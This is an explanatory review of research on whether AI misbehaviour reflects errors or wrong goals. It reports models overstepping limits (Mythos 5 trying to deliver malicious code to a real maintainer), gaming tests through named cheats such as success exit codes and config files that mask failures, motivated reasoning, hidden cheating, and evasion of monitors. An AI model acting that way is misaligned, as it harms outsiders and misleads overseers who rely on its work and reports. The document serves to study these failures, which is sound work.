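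A question can also make the model consider something it otherwise would not have. The answer shows what the model can work out when someone raises the issue, which may differ from what it took into account during the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the model had the relevant knowledge but did not use it, which is closer to recklessness than to ignorance.

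As the attack went on, Mythos 5 also said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers tracked this by repeating their questions after every turn in the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. A language model that reviewed the results of Mythos 5's commands found evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of these runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one. Mythos 5's stated belief was moving away from the evidence and toward the conclusion that would excuse its actions.

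### Repeating the run

One bad run might be a fluke, so to see how widespread the behavior was, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models several times on each. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
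| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

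Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 replays of the July incident, so the attack was clearly not a matter of chance. But a high rate alone doesn't indicate a wrong goal, since a consistent misunderstanding would produce the same mistake every time. The rate also depends on where a run starts. These replays began when the model was about to submit malicious code, so they are little evidence of how often it would get that far.

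Low rates are just as hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. The newer Claude models may have behaved well because they recognized a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, but its successors raised it much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain because in 89% of runs it said that the results of its commands were fabricated.

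### Reading the reasoning

Written reasoning can reveal a plan that the actions alone would not, but the absence of a thought from that reasoning proves little. In the replays of the July incident, models considered harm to real people or systems in writing in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. In the remaining runs, the model may not have thought about harm, or may not have written the thought down.

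The AISI researchers also examined how Mythos 5 justified its claim that the maintainer was simulated. They checked its answers to direct questions for 15 kinds of bad argument. In 90% of the answers, the model cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. The mistake about dates looks like an ordinary error from a model whose training data ended earlier. The researchers found similar arguments in a preliminary look at the model's reasoning.

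Every bad argument that Järviniemi and colleagues identified favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training on task completion favored models that reach whatever conclusion lets them continue. They had no access to the details of that training, so their evidence for this cause is indirect.

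The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it first appears. The maintainer was a real person, so the researchers had less reason to look for flaws in arguments for that conclusion, and anyone who has settled on a false belief tends to argue for it. Mythos 5 also kept attacking when it could say that a real person would suffer, which is stronger evidence. In the replays, its behavior fits competent pursuit of task completion better than an honest mistake. This is less certain for the original run, because the model did not have the clarifications then.

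Motivated reasoning makes a wrong goal look like an error, which is a particular problem for anyone who uses a model's reasoning to tell the two apart. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that its monitoring software would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in one of the company's earlier incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem acceptable. A model's remark that it is in a simulation is also weak evidence that it is in one, since OpenAI reported simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by training known beliefs into a model, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about the scorer.

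### When there is only a screenshot

Researchers can't replay most incidents, and for many, the only evidence is a striking transcript. Summerfield and colleagues, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), compare research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied too heavily on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in the animals. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list related criticisms of scheming experiments, including that they may encourage the bad behavior they report, lack a hypothesis, or show only that a model can scheme when prompted. The AISI replays largely avoid these faults because they began with behavior nobody had set out to provoke and tested a specific explanation for it.

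Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for scheming outside experiments by collecting about 3.4 million posts from the social network X. They used one language model to discard irrelevant posts and another to score the remaining 183,420 based on their text and any screenshots. A post counted as an incident if it scored at least 5 out of 9. That score required clear evidence of misaligned or covert behavior and a scheming-related explanation more plausible than a mundane one. They instructed the scoring model to "default to mundane error" in doubtful cases.

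After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026. The highest-scoring incident, with 8 points, involved an agent that proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which had not explicitly called for anything like this.

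Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion, so a threshold of 6 would have left only 182. Scores near the threshold are also uncertain. On 52 sample posts, two human experts had an agreement score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The scoring model's agreement with the experts' consensus was slightly higher, at 0.77.

Treating unclear cases as errors is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, given how often software goes wrong. But some wrong goals will then be counted as errors, especially when the agent hides its actions well or gives an innocent explanation. A screenshot of Mythos 5 discussing "personas" could easily have looked like honest confusion. The rule also can't correct for instructions that a screenshot leaves out, so some of the 698 incidents may be misunderstandings. The rule probably distorts the total more than the trend.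 Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, and the rule could explain that rise only if the share of real cases it missed had fallen sharply.

If someone can still run the agent, they can also use the other tests. The table shows how these apply to the billing agent that rewrote its tests to accept wrong totals. Even if the agent could not repair the program, it could have reported that, so its ability to report honestly matters as well as its skill at repairs.

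| Test | Suggests an error | Suggests a wrong goal | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lock the test files and ask for the same repair | The agent can't repair the program | It repairs the program | It may succeed only once in many tries |
| Say that the tests must not change | It repairs the program or reports failure | It makes the program recognize the tests and print the expected answers | It may have understood before and only now be obeying |
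| Ask separately whether the programmer would accept rewritten tests | It says yes, because it thinks the tests are out of date | It says no | The question may raise a point it had not considered |
| Repeat the task with other bugs | It rewrites only tests that look out of date | It rewrites tests whenever the repair is hard | A consistent misunderstanding also repeats |
| Read its reasoning | It concludes that the tests use an old tax rate | It plans to hide the change | It may have made up an innocent reason |

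## Whether cheating is a narrow habit or a general goal

Suppose these tests show that the billing agent could have repaired the program and could tell that the programmer would object to doctored tests. That would make an innocent error unlikely, but it wouldn't show what the agent learned in training. It may have learned a shortcut, such as editing any test that keeps failing. It may have learned reward-seeking across many tasks, meaning that it chooses actions by what it believes its scorer will reward. Or learning to cheat may have changed its character, so that it also lies or does damage when no score is at stake.

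The three possibilities would lead to different behavior and need different remedies. Developers can train away a shortcut by fixing the tasks that rewarded it, but the same fix might only teach a reward-seeking agent which kinds of cheating its scorer detects.

| Situation | Learned shortcut | Reward-seeking | Change of character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new kind of task | Cheats if the task resembles those in training | Cheats by any method it expects to score | Also misbehaves in ways unrelated to scores |
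| The shortcut stops working | Keeps trying it, at least for a while | Switches to whatever scores now, which may be honest work | May drop that cheat but misbehaves elsewhere |
| The scorer and the user want different things | Follows its routine, whatever the scorer wants | Sides with the scorer | May defy both |

Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that cheating and reward-seeking can occur separately. In an early experiment, a program playing a boat-racing game went around in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. This was reward hacking, but the program had no concept of a reward. Conversely, a model might consider writing the expected answers straight into its code and decide against it only because a grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward without cheating, so a low cheating rate doesn't show that a model has stopped caring about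 its score.

### Searching for answers that are not there

Developers often make training tasks for coding agents out of old bugs. They take a public software project, restore the code to its state just before a bug was fixed, and ask the agent to fix it. The project's stored history may still contain the real fix, which the agent can then copy.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested what agents do when they cannot look up the answer. Gui removed all later versions from the history, deleted leftover data, blocked internet access and made the files read-only. Nine models then attempted 20 tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, three times each. Nearly all of them looked for the answer anyway. They typically began with an honest attempt and started searching when it stalled. They looked for later changes in the project's history, then for deleted ones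 in its raw storage, and finally searched the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests.

Only two tasks prompted no searching. Both were among the easiest by Gui's measure, and one was to correct an email address in a copyright notice. The models also differed a great deal. MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched for answers in nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, while Kimi K2.7 did nothing suspicious on those ten beyond one check of installed software that Gui considers ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 made only that same check in all 20 tasks.

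Gui argues that the searching is a shortcut models learned in training environments that leaked answers. Like a habit, it persists where it no longer works. However, the agents could not have known beforehand that Gui had removed the answers. A reward-seeking agent would also have searched, since searching takes little effort and might succeed. Each run also started afresh, so no agent could learn from its failures in earlier runs.

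The agents' written reasoning doesn't establish whether cheating is a narrow habit or a general goal. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that it was in "a benchmark setup" and that the fix might still be somewhere in the files. It checked one hiding place after another, tried the network, then gave up searching and planned its own repair. Working out how the task was prepared and trying another route whenever one fails looks more like pursuing a goal than following a fixed routine. But a model trained on many tasks with leaked solutions could have learned this whole sequence as a routine, and Gui found that different models used similar commands.

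Gui's data therefore don't exclude reward-seeking. They also can't show whether the agents' character changed, because the agents did only programming tasks. Comparing one copy of a model trained on tasks whose answers can be found by searching with another trained on tasks whose answers can't would help. Researchers could also lead an agent to believe that its scorer deducts points for searching. An agent that searches only out of habit should continue, while a reward-seeking agent should stop.

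### Changing what a model believes about its scorer

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran experiments of this second kind. A reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave alike as long as the scorer rewards what users want, so the researchers made models believe that the scorer rewarded something else.

The researchers taught the models what each party preferred by training them on synthetic documents, such as news articles, meeting transcripts and style guides, with about 4,600 for each party's preference. The documents never showed an AI system acting on these preferences, so the models had no such behavior to imitate. Stating the parties' disagreement in the prompt would not have worked well, because a model may disbelieve the statement or suspect a test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the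 user preferred.

Most of the preferences concerned harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy of a model learned that the scorer preferred single quotes and users preferred double. Another copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

gap = share using single quotes when the scorer prefers them − share using single quotes when users prefer them

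If the first copy used single quotes in 80% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 60 percentage points in the scorer's favor. A negative gap would mean the model followed the users' preference instead. The method needs two opposed preferences because models that learned about only one party tended to treat the others as agreeing with it.

A gap in percentages can be misleading when a model already uses one style nearly all the time, since the share has little room to rise. The researchers therefore converted each share *r* to log-odds, ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)), before averaging. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts about as much as a rise from 95% to 98%.

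To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters, to please the scorer, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the scorer. They attribute this to weak training of that version, partly because the original model already leaned toward the scorer.

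They then tested four snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the scorer's influence on the model grew during the run, whether it was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The influence of those other parties relative to one another changed comparatively little, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to whatever it had read. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but small or uncertain on the other two.

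Another experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing its task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool for the task. One copy had learned that the scorer rewarded finishing and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the scorer rewards finishing | Believes the scorer rewards honesty | Difference |
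| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents. The experiment therefore made a model that usually broke its promise keep it, by convincing it that the scorer rewarded honesty. This happened even though the same documents said that its developer's leadership preferred a finished task. A test involving falsified reports produced a similar pattern. This behavior is hard to explain as a fixed routine, because a routine would not depend so heavily on what the model believes the scorer rewards.

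Learning to cheat can also make a model more reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model followed the scorer's preference between two ways of building a list in code, before and after that training. The average gap rose from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

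An agent that had learned only to edit tests would have no reason to consider which way of building lists its scorer rewards. So the training taught gpt-oss-120b, at least, something more general than the shortcut. This is the best evidence here against the view that cheating is always a narrow habit. The much smaller change in Kimi K2.5 shows that a model that learns the shortcut doesn't always learn the general lesson, or at least not as strongly.

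Some evidence comes from models' internal representations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that during training, Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished easier-to-hack environments from harder ones. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell. The model was using information about its grader, even where its written reasoning did not mention one.

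These results may not apply to other models. The increase over training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the increase with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training by reward, but did not find it. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have instilled the beliefs strongly enough. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method extensively to get reliable results, so they warn that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous.

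They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of setting. A model might think about its grader in programming tasks that resemble its training but try to be helpful in ordinary conversation. Reward-seeking of this kind would be much broader than one shortcut but would not govern everything the model does.

### Why varied training may favor a general goal

Researchers have begun to study mathematically why some traits become more common during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring the training pressures responsible. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training by reward favors reward-seeking, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes it more likely.

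A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose training has 1,000 steps, divided equally among several types of task, and each step makes any strategy that succeeds in it 1% more common. Each type of task has a shortcut that works only on that type, while reward-seeking works on all of them. Each shortcut starts out 100 times as common as reward-seeking.

| Types of task | Steps that strengthen each shortcut | Growth of each shortcut | Growth of reward-seeking | Which is more common at the end |
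| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 21,000-fold | 21,000-fold | The shortcut, 100 times |
| 2 | 500 | 145-fold | 21,000-fold | Reward-seeking, 1.4 times |
| 10 | 100 | 2.7-fold | 21,000-fold | Reward-seeking, 77 times |

The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. Even if reward-seeking starts out rarer, it can still dominate by the end of training if there is enough additional variety in the training.

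The calculation assumes that reward-seeking succeeds as often as each shortcut and that practicing it on one type of task strengthens it on all the others. It also leaves out honest helpfulness, or doing what the user wants, which is a general strategy too. Reward-seeking scores higher than honest helpfulness only on tasks where the scorer rewards something users don't want, so variety alone doesn't favor it. If every scorer were accurate, the two strategies would score equally well, and training would have no way to remove reward-seeking if it arose.

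Højmark and colleagues conclude from this that the usual remedy for a system like the CoinRun agent may not work on a model whose goal is the score. The remedy is to add training situations in which the wrong goal scores badly, but it fails if the model can predict what will score well in those situations.

A model could also pursue high scores as a means to something else, such as keeping its developers from changing it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that such a model would need extra reasoning about when a high score serves its longer-term goal. If that reasoning never changes what the model does in training, it may disappear, leaving a model that pursues high scores for their own sake. This is an argument about what training tends to produce, not an observation, and the experiments with contrasting beliefs can't distinguish the two motives.

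Cheating by current models probably falls somewhere between a set of shortcuts and the pursuit of a single goal. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes their misbehavior as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like a general drive to do well in training and evaluations.

### A change of character

Reward-seeking doesn't explain why a model that learned to cheat on code would behave badly where nothing is scored. The explanation may be that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from text by all sorts of people, and that training it in one bad behavior makes it more like the characters who behave that way. OpenAI describes this as a change of persona. Training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in many others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. OpenAI's researchers found a pattern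 of internal activity that grew stronger when this happened, and they could improve the model's behavior by weakening the pattern or worsen it by strengthening the pattern.

In such experiments, the model learned to write insecure code from examples that researchers chose for the purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, reported the same effect from training by reward. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, through either synthetic documents or its prompt, and then trained it on programming environments from Anthropic's own production training. The cheats included ending the test program early with an exit code that meant success, returning an object that counted as equal to any value the test compared it with, and adding a configuration file that made failed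 tests appear as passes.

The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and try to sabotage research code. Neither a learned shortcut nor ordinary reward-seeking predicts the cooperation, because helping a malicious user does not make a failing test pass. Safety training on chat-like prompts then made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

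The experiment shows that cheating can lead to a broader change of character, but not that it usually does, because the researchers supplied the model with the cheats and picked environments where they worked. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* also reports some misalignment, outside a company's production training. The outcome may depend on what a model associates with cheating. Newer models have probably read a lot about coding agents that tamper with tests but are otherwise harmless, so they may come to resemble those agents instead of villains.

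In the Anthropic study, researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to the other misbehavior. The model earned reward for the same actions with or without permission, so the other misbehavior must have depended on how it interpreted them. Permission changes that interpretation because cheating is a sign of bad character only when it goes against someone's wishes.

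Højmark and colleagues offer a different explanation, which fits reward-seeking. Without permission to cheat, every successful cheat teaches the model to put its grader's approval ahead of the real task. With permission, the developer's request is closer to what the grader rewards, so the model has less need to choose between them. Both accounts explain why permission helps, but a change of character more easily explains why the model helps malicious users. Permission isn't a complete remedy, since Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which it still led to unwanted behavior.

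Forbidding the cheats during training seems to be a poor alternative if the scorer keeps rewarding them. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four smaller models with the same three cheats available. Instructions not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it, and the models' reasoning often hid or disguised it. When questioned, one of these models still recognized the methods as cheats but described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating. This rules out simple ignorance of what the methods were, but the study did not test whether the models had become worse in other respects.

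Several of these observations would fit together if models learned a different character for each setting. *RL creates split personas* argues that training by reward teaches a model to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in the current context. The persona would include values as well as beliefs, such as the belief that its surroundings are simulated. This could explain why the same model cheats flagrantly on some tasks and seems well behaved on others, as Anthropic's model did after its safety training. The author offers no new experiments and calls the idea far from proven. The idea also makes the three readings harder to separate, because a persona that appears only in certain coding tasks, and only to win reward, would fit all three.

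### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also start cheating by copying other agents, without being trained to cheat. Hu and colleagues showed coding agents several programs that had passed their tests and asked the agents to use them as references for a new task. The programs came from a small model that had learned to cheat, mainly by adding the configuration file that turns failures into passes. The table gives the share of the agents' own programs with a confirmed cheat.

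| Agent | After 3 reference programs | After 10 reference programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Some agents may have copied the configuration file innocently, because it looks like a normal part of a project's test setup and the earlier programs included it. Agents were much less likely to copy a cheat that ended the test program early, which looks out of place in a solution. Even after ten reference programs, Claude Opus 4.7 used that cheat only 18.6% of the time. The difference suggests that at least some agents were following what looked like a convention, though they could also have preferred the cheat that was easier to justify.

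Cheating can persist after the original cheater has left. In a chain of agents, each using the previous agent's passing programs as references, let *k* be the number of references each agent sees. Let θ be the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheating reference, and *u* its success rate when it sees none. If cheats are still rare, each link in the chain multiplies their share of the passing programs by about

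*k* × θ / *u*

With five references and a 10% chance of copying a cheat, the factor is about 0.6 for an agent that succeeds honestly 80% of the time, and the cheating dies out. If honest work succeeds only 30% of the time, the factor is about 1.7 and the cheating spreads. Hu and colleagues did find that cheating persisted in several chains on hard tasks. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, it became more common and the justifications in the code grew more persuasive.

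Cheating agents can also affect a team whose other members don't copy them. Hu and colleagues found that an agent that assigns work to others can come to favor the cheaters without cheating itself. They also found that cheating programs can survive when a system combines several candidates or chooses among them. When the coding agent or a separate agent reviewed the code, the delivered work contained fewer cheats, but the separate reviewers could also reject genuine solutions.

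The copying doesn't show what goal the agents were pursuing. All the reference programs had passed their tests, so an agent that wanted a high score might have copied a method that seemed to work. An agent might also have taken its teammates' code as the normal way to do things. In either case, a model's cheating rate when it works alone may be a poor guide to how often it will cheat in a team.

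## Whether failures become more consistent or more erratic as models improve

Even an agent that works alone may cheat in one run and repair the program honestly in the next. If a better model's remaining failures are all alike, it may be pursuing a wrong goal, while failures that vary from run to run look more like blunders. Researchers have tried to tell which is happening by dividing a model's error into a part that recurs and a part that varies between runs.

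### Bias and variance

Suppose the billing agent attempts the same repair many times, scoring 1 when the program works and 0 when it doesn't. It succeeds with probability *p*, and the intended score is always 1. The usual measure of error is the average squared distance from the intended score, which in this case is simply the failure rate, 1 − *p*. It has two parts:

error = bias² + variance

1 − *p* = (1 − *p*)² + *p* × (1 − *p*)

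Bias is the gap between the agent's average score and the intended score, so it reflects failure that recurs. Variance is the average squared distance between each score and the agent's own average, so it reflects inconsistency. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error incoherence = variance / error = *p* × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*

| Success rate | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
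| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

An agent that fails nine times in ten therefore has an error incoherence of 0.1, and one that fails once in ten has an error incoherence of 0.9. Both agents have the same variance, so the second scores higher only because it has almost no consistent error.

For several tasks, researchers divide the total variance by the total error, so the result can differ from the overall success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time on each of two repairs has an error incoherence of 0.5. An agent that always succeeds on the first and never on the second has the same overall success rate but an error incoherence of 0.

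### The hot mess theory

The idea that smarter systems might fail more erratically comes from the machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023). He pointed out that the usual fear about superintelligent AI, that it will relentlessly pursue a slightly wrong goal, assumes "supercoherence", meaning behavior much more consistent than that of any person or institution. Humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they change their minds and sabotage their own plans, so a smarter AI might also be a "hot mess".

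Sohl-Dickstein tested this with a small survey of colleagues who had all done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 animals, well-known people, organizations and machine learning models. The others, who didn't know the hypothesis, ranked the whole list, some by intelligence and the rest by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent.

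The survey measured opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment and suggested that a clever creature may seem incoherent because people don't understand its plans. He also noted that a less coherent system can still be more effective, since effectiveness is roughly a system's total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 40 while that fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, effectiveness doubles from 8 to 16.

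### Tests on language models

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured error incoherence instead of relying on opinions, as the survey had. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, did the research in an Anthropic fellowship program in summer 2025. They mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all of which are now far behind the best systems.

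The models answered science questions from GPQA and general exam questions from MMLU, and repaired software in SWE-bench. They also answered questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task. For SWE-bench, they applied the formula above to each software test. For the multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a logarithmic measure, which penalizes a model more when it gives the right answer a lower probability. Other measures gave similar patterns.

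The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held for every model and type of task. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every try, but the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

Models also reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. They split each model's attempts at its median reasoning length for that question. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error incoherence was much higher in the longer half. They call this spontaneous extra reasoning "overthinking". When they instead increased reasoning through the models' settings, accuracy improved and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

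*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer attempts could produce more varied answers whoever is answering, because a long argument could support several answers to a question, while a short one may make only one or two seem plausible. The experiment doesn't rule this out, so it can't show that long reasoning itself makes models erratic. It still gives some reason to expect long attempts to be less repeatable.

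The results on model size were mixed. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than smaller models' errors on the easier groups, but more incoherent on the hardest group. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent with size on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

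Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of their own, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. Here variance's share of the error rose more uniformly with model size, because bias shrank much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right target before they learned to pursue it reliably.

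Combining attempts makes errors less incoherent. In a test with o4-mini, averaging the probabilities from *E* answers divided the variance by about *E* and left the bias unchanged. For example, if single answers had a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, error incoherence would be 75%. Averaging ten answers would cut the variance to 0.03 and error incoherence to about 23%. Combining attempts is much harder for agents because they can't average an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, with other attempts.

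### Industrial accidents and reward hacking

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. They imagine an AI that is trying to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

They also argue that a language model isn't naturally an optimizer, a system whose every step serves some fixed objective. Very few of the ways a complex system could behave would make it an optimizer, so developers should expect to work hard to produce one. A critic replied that very few possible systems write grammatical English either, yet training reliably produces models that do. One of the researchers accepted this and answered that developers have to work for every useful property, including the right goal. The argument therefore can't establish whether competent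 pursuit or the right goal will come first. The study's only direct evidence on that question comes from the small trained optimizers.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps, one between a model's behavior and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the developers intended. Better training can shrink variance and the first gap, but not the second, so it cannot correct a wrong goal that the training rewards. If the billing agent's training rewarded only passing tests, a perfectly trained agent might doctor the tests every time, making its error entirely consistent. This is why the researchers say reward hacking deserves relatively more attention.

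They believed their own tasks had no important gap of the second kind. Their measurements therefore cover errors on well-scored tasks and don't show whether cheating becomes more or less consistent as models improve. They base their case for studying reward hacking on this reasoning about bias and on the claim that untrained goals are a smaller worry than many people think.

### What a high share of variance leaves open

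Error incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much consistent error a model makes. Two models can both score 80%, one with a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08, the other with 0.10 and 0.40, even though the second makes five times as much consistent error. RobertM (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, gives a more extreme example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error incoherence would be at least 99.9%, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude that such a model won't coherently pursue goals against our interests.

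One of the study's researchers replied to RobertM that this model would be in a much better position than one with mostly consistent errors. If it pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, that goal would tend to differ between copies of the model and over time. The researcher made an exception for a model that developers had directly trained toward a bad goal.

The reply assumes that the measured errors are a fair sample of what the model will do later. RobertM objects that a deceptive model could look friendly and make only random-looking errors for as long as anyone was measuring it. The researcher answers that a deceptive model's failures would count as bias because the model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. This is true of observed failures, but a measurement can't include failures that the model holds back until after the measurement.

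Consistent errors also don't necessarily come from a wrong goal. A broken program that always prints the same answer has an error incoherence of 0, and so does a model that has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time, but both are capability failures. RobertM argues the same about the trained optimizers, where the smaller models missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path to it, not because they were aiming elsewhere. The fall in bias with model size therefore shows improving skill and is little evidence about how goals develop. The researcher thinks that trends in small systems have often continued in much larger ones, and that they predict advanced AI better than thought experiments do, but this doesn't establish that the trend in bias concerns goals at all.

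A better argument goes in the other direction, from a wrong goal to consistent errors. David Johnston, commenting on RobertM's post, argued that a highly capable system with a wrong goal would usually know the best way to achieve it and have no reason to act at random. If it instead picked a new goal each day, it would keep undoing its own work. On this view, erratic failures are some evidence against the feared combination of great skill and a stable wrong goal. The CoinRun agent, which kept running to the right, fits this argument well.

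Another commenter pointed out that varied behavior is sometimes the best strategy. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a strong opponent is to choose at random, and a system looking for new ideas should try different things. What the researchers score determines whether this variety adds to error incoherence. A player that wins every match looks erratic if they record each move, but perfectly consistent if they record only the winner.

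The measure can also mislead when applied to coding agents. Suppose an agent repairs a program honestly in 96% of runs and tampers with the tests in the other 4%, which is about Claude Fable 5.2's overall cheating rate in Gray Swan's scenarios. Its error incoherence on that task is 0.96, even though it skillfully pursued the wrong goal in every failed run. To detect this, researchers would have to compare what the failed runs achieved. If they all ended with passing tests and a broken program, the agent would have had the same aim in each, even though it rarely failed.

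Inconsistent failures can also have different causes. An agent may lose an instruction during a long task, as Summer Yue's email agent apparently did, and repeating the instruction just before the risky step should help. An agent may also act without checking a fact it could easily have looked up, and giving it an easy way to ask for information should help with that. Or it may waver between two conflicting values, which neither remedy would resolve. Developers therefore can't choose a remedy from a single ratio.

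### The researchers' revisions

A coauthor agreed with RobertM that the word "coherence" caused confusion. The study measured only whether a model's errors were consistent across repeated attempts, not how many errors it made or whether errors within a single attempt had a common cause. The coauthor also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

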